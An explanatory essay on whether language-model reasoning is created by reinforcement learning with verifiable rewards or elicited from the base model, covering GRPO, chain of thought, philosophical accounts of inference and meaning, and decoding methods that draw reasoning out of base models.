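# Reasoning in language models: learned in reasoning training or already in the base model

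## How a text predictor becomes a reasoning model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model that only continues text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to make the model answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, much of this later work has gone into reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and do far better than earlier models on mathematics and programming. People disagree on whether that working amounts to reasoning, and on whether post-training creates the ability or draws on one the base model already has. Both disputes depend on details of how the training works.

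### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining changes $\theta$ to lower the sum of $-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all the training text, which is the same as making that text more probable under the model.

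Because the probabilities multiply, small changes per token have large effects on long answers. If each token in a 200-token solution has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the whole solution is right about 13% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it is right about 82% of the time. A modest shift in next-token probabilities can therefore look like a new ability.

To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the network again. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how adventurous the draw is. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

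$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

If three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and near zero the program picks the top candidate every time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning at temperature 0.6. They also applied a common cut-off, top-p 0.95, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

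A model can give different answers to the same question, so "the model can solve this" means that it has some probability of solving it in a given number of attempts, under given sampling settings.

### Why prediction might reward inference

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that prediction leads to understanding in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). When the last page of a detective novel is about to name the culprit, the next token is a name. Sutskever argued that a system that puts high probability on the right name must have picked up something significant about the plot. A simpler example is a proof that reads "$n = 2k$, therefore $n^2 =$". The next tokens are "$4k^2$", and a network that can do the algebra will predict such tokens well across many proofs.

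But the training objective rewards the right token however the network arrives at it. The proof about even numbers appears in many textbooks, so the network can memorize it. It may learn who a novel's culprit is from a review elsewhere in the training data, or guess the least suspicious character, which may be a good bet in that genre. The name is also only one of perhaps 100,000 tokens in the book, and a network can predict the rest very well while guessing badly at that one. And the network is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including their mistakes, so on a page of wrong homework answers, the best prediction is a wrong answer.

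Sutskever called the argument intuitive. He also called "understanding" a nebulous concept, whereas prediction is easy to measure. It seems right to treat the argument as an intuition, because it shows that inference would help a predictor but not how much inference any given predictor performs. A model can write fluently without inference. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that smaller models asked for step-by-step solutions wrote "fluent but illogical" ones and scored worse than when they answered directly.

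### One word problem, stage by stage

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

A base model that receives only this question may not answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lists of questions are common in the training text, so the model might likewise follow the apple problem with one about oranges.

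A solved example placed before the question sets the format of the model's answer. Wei and colleagues show this with the apple problem, using the same model parameters for both prompts. When the example gave only an answer, the model gave only an answer too, 27. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The written working is a chain of thought: the text between the question and the final answer. It can help for a mechanical reason. The network spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each token, so a direct answer must come out of a single pass, subtraction and addition together. Once "3" is on the page it becomes part of the input, and the next step is only 3 + 6. For a model that writes a chain $c$ before its answer $a$, the probability of giving that answer to a question $q$ is a sum over all the chains it might write:

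$$p_\theta(a\mid q)=\sum_{c}p_\theta(c\mid q)\,p_\theta(a\mid q,c)$$

Training can raise the probability of a correct answer by making good chains of reasoning more common, or by making the answer follow more reliably from the chain.

The next stage teaches the model to write such chains without an example in the prompt. Developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to imitate them. One source is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes. In one training problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution finds the total by dividing 48 by 2 to get 24, then adding 48 and 24 to get 72. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the set only if their answers agreed. Training on solutions written by a stronger model instead of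 people is called distillation.

Lambert explains that imitation uses the same loss function as pretraining, except that only the response tokens count. After enough of this training, the model gives a worked answer to the bare apple question. However, the loss may penalize a correct solution worded differently from the contractor's much more than it penalizes writing 3 + 6 = 8, where only one token out of forty or so is wrong.

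### Reward for a correct answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, reverses those priorities. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answer, and the wording no longer matters. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its reward from a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR needs only problems with checkable answers, such as a number to match or a set of tests for a piece of code to pass. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, the aim is to maximise

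$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],\qquad r(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

where $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal D$, $y$ is a complete response from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In words: the average share of sampled answers that pass the check.

Downes (2026), in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, illustrates the change of goal with the blogger Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other picks the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but it would be strange to call the second program a move predictor. The comparison is fair about the change of goal, but it also suggests that the language model finds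 reasoning that was not in the text it learned from, as the second program finds lines of play that were not in recorded games. Whether language models do this is disputed.

The verifier usually checks only the final answer, as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) explains. If the correct answer is 9, a response that says 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 9 earns full reward despite its two errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led a Google model, LaMDA 137B, to correct answers on GSM8K, and found that two had reached them by coincidence. That rate is low, but the problems were easy and the model had not been trained with rewards based only on the final answer.

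The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) still describes as widely adopted. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO takes the estimate from the model's other attempts at the same problem:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
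2. Score each response, giving rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Compute each response's advantage, its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Adjust the parameters to raise the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage, and to lower it in responses with a negative one.

Suppose the model tries the apple problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or a pointless detour. Over many problems, the advantages given to detours should average out.

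Two restraints keep each update small. The algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the group was sampled. The original version also subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that many later training runs for reasoning models dropped this penalty to let the model explore further.

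If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. *G3PO* (2026) lists this among the algorithm's known weaknesses, along with the opposite problem, that a lone correct response gets an advantage that grows with the size of the group. In a group of size $G$, that advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or nearly 8 for a group of 64, so one rare success can change the model a lot. But a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts yields at least one correct response in only 47% of groups of 64, and a problem that it solves once in ten thousand attempts does so in only 0.6%. Many teams therefore remove the easiest and hardest problems before training and, according to Lambert, keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

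RLVR thus reinforces correct answers the model can already produce. It may still add new abilities, because each update changes the model that generates the next group of answers. Training on problems the model can sometimes solve may help it solve others that it previously could not.

### Where the stages blur

Actual training runs have more stages than this, and the boundary between base model and post-training is less clear than the names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete case, with all the data public. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then added 100 billion tokens of prediction on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a stage on long documents. The reasoning version was then trained to imitate worked solutions, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with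 RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the prediction stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

The mid-training data included written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A base model of this kind has therefore already been trained on many chains of thought before it is rewarded for producing one. The team also released a variant trained with RLVR directly from the base model, so that others can study what the reward adds when they know exactly what data the model was trained on before.

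Final scores do not measure how much each training stage contributed to a model's reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think solves 78.1% of the problems on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, while the previous generation's Olmo 2 Instruct, which is the same size, solves 0.9%. But the developers changed the pretraining data, the mid-training and the post-training between the two models.

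### Two separate questions

Whether a model reasons depends on how it gets from a problem to an answer, which is a separate question from whether post-training created that process. For example, a base model might solve a problem by valid steps in one attempt out of fifty, and RLVR might raise that to forty-nine. The model would then be reasoning, but post-training would only have made an existing ability reliable. Or RLVR might teach the model a new shortcut that works on the training problems but fails on slightly different ones, and few people would call that reasoning.

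*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, suggested that reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its "fundamental capabilities". Lambert long described post-training as elicitation, which means drawing out potential in the base model, but now expects that view to hold only for light post-training.

The answer affects forecasts of progress. If post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, pretraining limits what a model can do, and more reinforcement learning improves reliability only up to that limit. If post-training creates abilities, adding computing power to it is a separate way to improve models, with a lot of room left to scale. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By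 2026 a single experimental run could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. Results from the smaller runs of 2024 and 2025 may not hold for larger ones.

The answer also affects what a safety test or a benchmark can establish. An evaluator who tests a model as released measures what it does with one kind of prompt and a limited number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that average scores from such tests can underestimate what a model can do. If base models already contain the abilities, a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is absent, and anyone who can retrain the model may be able to bring it out cheaply. If the ability takes months of reinforcement learning to build, the same failure is more reassuring, at least about users who cannot afford the training.

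## Deciding what would count as reasoning, and what would count as new

People can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree on whether it reasons, because they mean different things by the word. Some mean that the model reliably solves problems it has not seen before. Others mean that it reaches its answers by the right kind of process. Many philosophers require, more specifically, that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. "New" has at least as many meanings, so a claim that training created a new ability can be true in one sense and false in another.

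### Reliable success on unfamiliar problems

The least demanding standard is based only on results. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts a system as succeeding at general reasoning if it does more than memorize and regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the domains people reason about, such as causation, logic and mathematics. The essay argues that the success of models such as GPT-4 should be uncontroversial by that standard.

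*Can Large Language Models Reason?*, a post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, ties reasoning to abstraction, and by that standard a single correct answer proves little. Someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not only 23 + 37, and can soon add in other number bases. In base 8, 23 + 37 is 62, so a model that still answers 60 has learned something narrower than addition.

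Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly asks in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that a system apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A claim that a system does this therefore needs to state a range of problems and a failure rate. It also needs some assurance that the problems were unfamiliar to the system, which is hard to get when the developer keeps the training data secret.

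### Why behaviour alone may not settle it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine to show that perfect results are compatible with no intelligence at all. He began with the strongest version he could find of the view he opposed, that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then imagined programmers making an enormous but finite list of every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

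This machine would pass any hour-long test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He allows that Martians who processed information quite differently from people could still be intelligent, and admits that he cannot say much about the right kind of process.

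Nobody could build the machine. On Block's rough figures, with $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in a conversation, the list would have $10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. That is fair, but behaviour can still be evidence. A model with a trillion parameters cannot store such a table, so if it handles a huge variety of fresh problems, it must rely at least partly on something more general than lookup.

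The more realistic worry is that a language model could combine remembered solutions, templates and shortcuts, and do well until a problem falls outside all of them. Block similarly suggested that a modest store of conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in a chat. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, good enough questions could expose a hybrid from its answers alone. But examiners have a limited supply of questions, which is a reason to look inside the network as well.

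### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

"Inference" has several meanings. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) uses it to mean drawing conclusions under uncertainty, and argues that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully different from that. Philosophers usually mean a step a thinker takes from one or more beliefs to another.

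Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. He holds that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this the Taking Condition.

The condition is meant to separate inference from association. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian describes a gloomy person who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always then thinks about the suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the fun is not the person's reason for believing in the suffering. A person who infers acquires a good or bad reason for their belief, and other people can hold them responsible for it. Boghossian therefore excludes machines, because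 people hold only a machine's designers, builders or users responsible. He says he is choosing the notion that matters to the theory of knowledge. No experiment on a language model could overturn that choice, and the choice has no bearing on how often the model is right.

Other philosophers think the condition is too demanding even for people. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, point out that children and animals seem to reason without having the concept of a reason. They also raise an old regress problem. If "these premises support that conclusion" is a further premise, the thinker needs another belief that the longer list of premises supports the conclusion, and so on forever. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account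 for all the knowledge people gain by inference.

McHugh and Way find a weaker idea plausible, that a reasoner treats the premises as supporting the conclusion. A researcher can test something close to this in a model. If the model has written 23 − 20 = 3 and is about to add 6, the researcher can change the 3 to a 4 and see whether the answer changes from 9 to 10.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply the distinction between inference and association to language models. Someone who got sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill at its smell, even after learning that the fish they ate was poisoned and that fish is generally harmless. Repeated exposure weakens an association like this, as does a new reward or penalty, but arguments do not. They compare further pretraining to repeated exposure, and training on human ratings to rewards and penalties. Prompting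 looks more like giving reasons, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and they hold that any beliefs a model has must be stored there. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate.

That conclusion depends heavily on where one thinks a model's beliefs are located. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning. Someone who thinks a model's temporary activations can hold beliefs will say that the model has responded to evidence.

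### Whether text alone can give a model meaning

A model that doesn't understand words could hardly judge that one statement supports another. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as characters or sounds, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which lies outside language.

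They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be B. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

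In 2021 Bender and colleagues introduced the metaphor of the "stochastic parrot". Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain the metaphor in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* as the view that a language model recombines likely sequences of words and can sound like a person without understanding what it produces, so nothing ties its output to the truth.

The octopus story contains a claim about what meaning is and a prediction that a system trained on form will fail when a request requires knowledge of the world. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Models in 2026 give sensible answers to questions like that. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to cover later models such as GPT-4 too, but its prediction of what they would be unable to answer has been largely inaccurate.

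The claim about meaning is harder to refute, because it depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning is a link to things outside language, a system whose only contact with the world is through language lacks it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies an inferentialist view to these models. On that view, the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it and what it follows from, and text contains a great deal of evidence about both. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects this reply, but grants that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output.

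Mathematical work has made the limits more exact. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes an earlier proof that a learner can reproduce the meanings of a language in which every expression means the same in all contexts, provided it can check which expressions are equivalent. The paper's own experiments found that language models can do this too. Ordinary language depends on context much more. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning $M$, for someone who has only the utterance $U$, as

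$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

where $C$ is the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context. The second is what the context would clear up and the words alone cannot. If the words leave four meanings equally likely, no system that has only the words can pick the right one more than a quarter of the time, however much text it was trained on. A builder who shouts "Slab!" wants someone to bring a slab, but the word does not say so.

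This does limit how well a model can guess what people mean. It matters much less for a self-contained mathematics problem, where the wording leaves little to guess, so it gives little reason to doubt a model's algebra.

The argument also covers less of current training than people often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They take the meaning of a program to be the function it computes, and give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. RLVR on programming tasks supplies some of what is missing, because the reward depends on what the model's code does when it runs. Cheng and Cotterell make a similar point about training on human preferences. A pass or fail from a set of tests connects the model only weakly to anything outside text, but Bender and Koller assume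 no connection at all.

### What critics and defenders hold now

Mitchell accepts that reasoning models do better than their predecessors, but she doubts the process. She told Quanta Magazine that the chain of thought may not reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. In her own research, she found models solving visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts. She wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them where nobody can easily check them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

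Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought is like mumbling to jog one's memory, in that it makes a useful continuation more likely, and its literal meaning may not matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says the failures in Apple's 2025 puzzle study came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would.

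In May 2026 that model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof is very strong evidence of success on unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence about the process that produced it, because OpenAI published only a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Kambhampati's hypothesis is compatible with the proof if "approximate retrieval" includes assembling a solution that nobody had written. But he would then need to say how far a solution must be from anything in the training data to count as evidence against retrieval, because otherwise no success could count against it.

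Others think the debate about minds is a mistake. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. Writing as CRS (2025) in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi calls them a new form of information retrieval and denies that they are reasoning systems. Someone writing a job application with a chatbot is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier letters. This describes the models' social role well, but it doesn't follow that they can't reason, since a device could pass on what people have written and also draw conclusions from it. Shalizi also argues that the models are fitted to reproduce the distribution of their training text, but this applies mainly to base models, because RLVR moves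 a model away from that distribution by design.

Downes thinks "next-token predictor" misdescribes current models because, as in the chess comparison, reinforcement learning has given them a different goal. But we can't infer from the new goal how the network reaches it, since a shortcut could earn the same reward. The form of the output isn't evidence against reasoning either. Gottlieb and colleagues, though critical, reject the argument that a system cannot have some mental capacity because it only predicts tokens.

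Kempt and Lavie go further and argue that simulated reasoning is a kind of reasoning, though a brittle one. They accept that a model that has only been pretrained might be a stochastic parrot, but deny that this is true of a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself. Their argument places the important change in post-training, so it depends on whether post-training adds anything new.

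### What "new" could mean

A language model gives a positive probability to every text it has room to write, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token more than zero. The strongest-sounding claim, that the base model could never have produced a given solution because the solution is absent from its distribution, is therefore false of every solution if taken literally. Even a network with random parameters would write any given 200-token proof about once in $10^{1000}$ attempts, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and roughly equal probabilities. Cut-offs such as top-p do reduce some probabilities to zero, but they are part of the sampling program, and anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

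A meaningful claim has to name a budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and it takes about $3/p$ attempts to make that chance 95%. A solution that the base model finds once in 50 attempts needs about 150. One that it finds once in a million needs three million, which may or may not be practical, depending on who is paying and whether a program can pick out the right answer. The prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum length belong to the budget too, and so does the definition of success. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 95% chance of hitting the right one within about 3,000 attempts. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, measures reach in this sense.

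An ability can also count as new if it combines old ones. Suppose a base model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two steps. If the steps are independent, it should complete both about 81% of the time. If it completes both only 5% of the time, and the reasoning model does so 80% of the time, then training has taught the model to combine steps it could already do separately. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of taste, but much human learning is of this kind.

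The base model may also have the whole ability but rarely use it. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system does in response to an input, from a capacity, which it may exercise only under certain internal conditions. A base model that checks its work when a prompt tells it to, but almost never otherwise, has the capacity without the disposition. Post-training can then make it check routinely. This counts as elicitation only if the prompt doesn't contain the method for solving the problem, because otherwise the model may have got the method from the prompt.

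Finally, the internal mechanism may be new. A network that used to recall the answers to common sums might learn to add digit by digit. Its answers to those sums would stay the same, so a test that used only those sums would miss the change. Conversely, scores can rise sharply because the network uses an old mechanism more often. All training changes some parameters, so a claim that the mechanism is new needs to mean that the reasoning model relies on a mechanism with no counterpart in the base model. Only evidence from the activations can directly support that claim.

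These meanings overlap. A model may never produce a particular combination of familiar steps in 10,000 attempts with a plain prompt, but produce it easily with a better prompt. One researcher can then report that training created the ability, and another that the base model already had it, without either making an experimental error.

### New to whom

Announcements often don't separate what is new to a model from what is new to people. When researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, the gain was new even to the people who had built the models, but the models had not changed. Similarly, an ability that a company reveals at a product launch is new to the public, but the company may have known about it for months.

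If a result is new to human knowledge, as the unit distance proof was, the model cannot have copied the whole solution from its training data. It could still have found the solution with abilities its base model already had, and outsiders cannot test this without access to both models. A model might also work out for itself something that mathematicians have long known. Google DeepMind, working with the mathematician Terence Tao, used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. The improvements were new to mathematics, but a rediscovery was new to the model only if the known solution was missing from its training data and from anything else it received.

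| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model reasons: it reliably solves unfamiliar problems | Fresh problems and altered versions of known ones, with the failure rate |
| The model reasons: it uses the right kind of process | Reading and changing its activations while it works |
| The model reasons: it takes premises to support conclusions | Changing a written step to see whether the conclusion changes with it; this tests only the weaker idea of treating premises as support |
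| New: absent from the base model's distribution | None, because every text has some probability |
| New: out of reach at a practical number of samples | Pass@k for both models, with the same stated budget and a check for lucky guesses |
| New: a combination of parts the base model had | Success on the parts compared with success on the whole, ideally in models whose training data is fully known |
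| New: present before but rarely triggered | Prompts, light training or steering vectors applied to the base model |
| New: a mechanism that did not exist before | Comparing the activations of the two models, and moving components from one to the other |
| New to the model | A search of its training data for the problem and its solution |
| New to its makers or to the public | Running the same test on earlier versions, and checking the dates of internal results |
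| New to human knowledge | A search of the literature, and a check of the result by experts or a proof-checking program |

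## Getting the most from a base model without training it

Anyone who claims that training gave a model an ability has to show that the base model lacked it. A low score doesn't prove this, because a base model may reach the right number and then keep writing until the grading program picks up a different one. Since 2020, hobbyists and researchers have repeatedly found ways to get much better answers from models without changing any parameters. Each discovery raised the score a reasoning model has to beat before anyone can credit its training with a new ability.

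### From a text adventure to a research method

GPT-3 was a base model when OpenAI opened it to outside developers in mid-2020. One of the first products to use it was AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which players type an action and the model continues the story. Players on the message board 4chan got the model to do arithmetic by having a character talk through the problem. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern Branwen, lists a 2020 thread in which players used Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, and another in which they talked to Holo, a "wise wolf". It also lists two posts by the Twitter user kleptid from 17 July 2020.

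In 2026 The Atlantic ran Reisner's article about these players, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. The headline slightly exaggerates, because Ling and colleagues (2017) had already trained a model to write out reasons while solving algebra problems. The players discovered that GPT-3 could do something similar with no extra training.

Latitude, the developer of AI Dungeon, also found that GPT-3 did better when prompted to give reasons. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021) describes two language tests on which OpenAI had found that GPT-3 scored no better than chance. One asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and "carries" in one about sound over water. The other asks whether a statement follows from a passage or contradicts it. The usual prompt was a series of examples,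 each with an input line and an output line. In the summer of 2020, a Latitude researcher added a line between the two that gave the reason for the answer. GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before each answer and scored above chance.

Latitude suspected that GPT-3 already had the relevant information but did not use it when answering in a single quick prediction. The post gives no scores. Branwen's directory lists a 2020 entry by Brockman on the word-meaning test with "69% Dev" in its title, meaning 69% on the development questions. Guessing yes or no would get about 50%.

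*Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) gave models a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps. It mostly trained them on examples with the steps filled in, so its results are weak evidence about what the base models could already do. The same year, OpenAI reported a result that also depended on training. Its system was trained to recognize its own mistakes and scored 55% on grade-school word problems, compared with 60% for a small sample of children aged nine to twelve.

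Wei and colleagues (2022) elicited step-by-step reasoning with only a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of their models, such as Google's PaLM, were true base models, but the OpenAI models they tested as GPT-3 had probably already been trained to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to get the final answer in a form a program could find. They also tested PaLM, but their main model was one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. An instruction-tuned model may have seen many step-by-step solutions in post-training, so its response to that phrase is poor evidence about base models.

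### Chains that need no prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) ruled out the possibility that worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to go step by step, contributed to the reasoning. Wang and Zhou gave base models, including the pretrained versions of PaLM 2 and Mistral 7B, only the question, and changed how the program picked the first token.

Suppose a base model gets the apple problem and its most probable first token is "27". Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, prints 27 and stops. Chain-of-thought decoding also tries the next most probable first tokens, up to perhaps the tenth, and continues greedily from each. One of them might be "The", which leads to "The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20", and eventually to 9.

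The program then has to choose among ten answers without knowing which is right. For each continuation, it measures the gap in probability between the top two candidates at the point where the final answer appears. If 27 had a probability of 0.40 when the model answered directly and 9 had 0.35, the gap is 0.05. After written working, 9 might have 0.95 and its nearest rival 0.02, a gap of 0.93. The program returns the answer with the largest gap, which here is 9.

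Wang and Zhou found that continuations from alternative first tokens often contained worked solutions. The base model could already write these solutions, but greedy decoding committed it to a bare answer at the first token. Trying the alternatives requires generating ten continuations instead of one.

### Sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens

While Wang and Zhou changed one token, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how the program chooses the entire response. They suspected that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, by moving probability towards responses that were already likely. If so, they should be able to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it without any training or a program to check the answers.

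Their target is the power distribution. If the base model gives a complete response $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the power distribution gives it

$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

With $\alpha=4$, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

This sounds like sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, and Karan and Du say that people often confuse the two. Low temperature raises the probability of each next token to the power $\alpha$ as the model goes along. The probability of a token already includes every way the text could continue after it, so low temperature adds up the continuations first and then takes the power. The power distribution takes the power of each complete response first and then adds up. For a candidate token $x_t$ after a given beginning, the two weights are

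$$\text{power: }\sum_{x_{>t}}p(x_0,\dots,x_T)^\alpha\qquad\qquad\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_{x_{>t}}p(x_0,\dots,x_T)\Big)^\alpha$$

where the sums run over all possible continuations $x_{>t}$.

Their example has two tokens, a and b, and responses two tokens long. The probabilities are 0.40 for *ab*, 0.25 each for *ba* and *bb*, and zero for *aa*. These add up to 0.90, so the first column below shows each divided by 0.9. The other two columns use $\alpha=2$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

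| Response | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *ab* | 44.4% | 56.1% | 39.0% |
| *ba* | 27.8% | 21.9% | 30.5% |
| *bb* | 27.8% | 21.9% | 30.5% |

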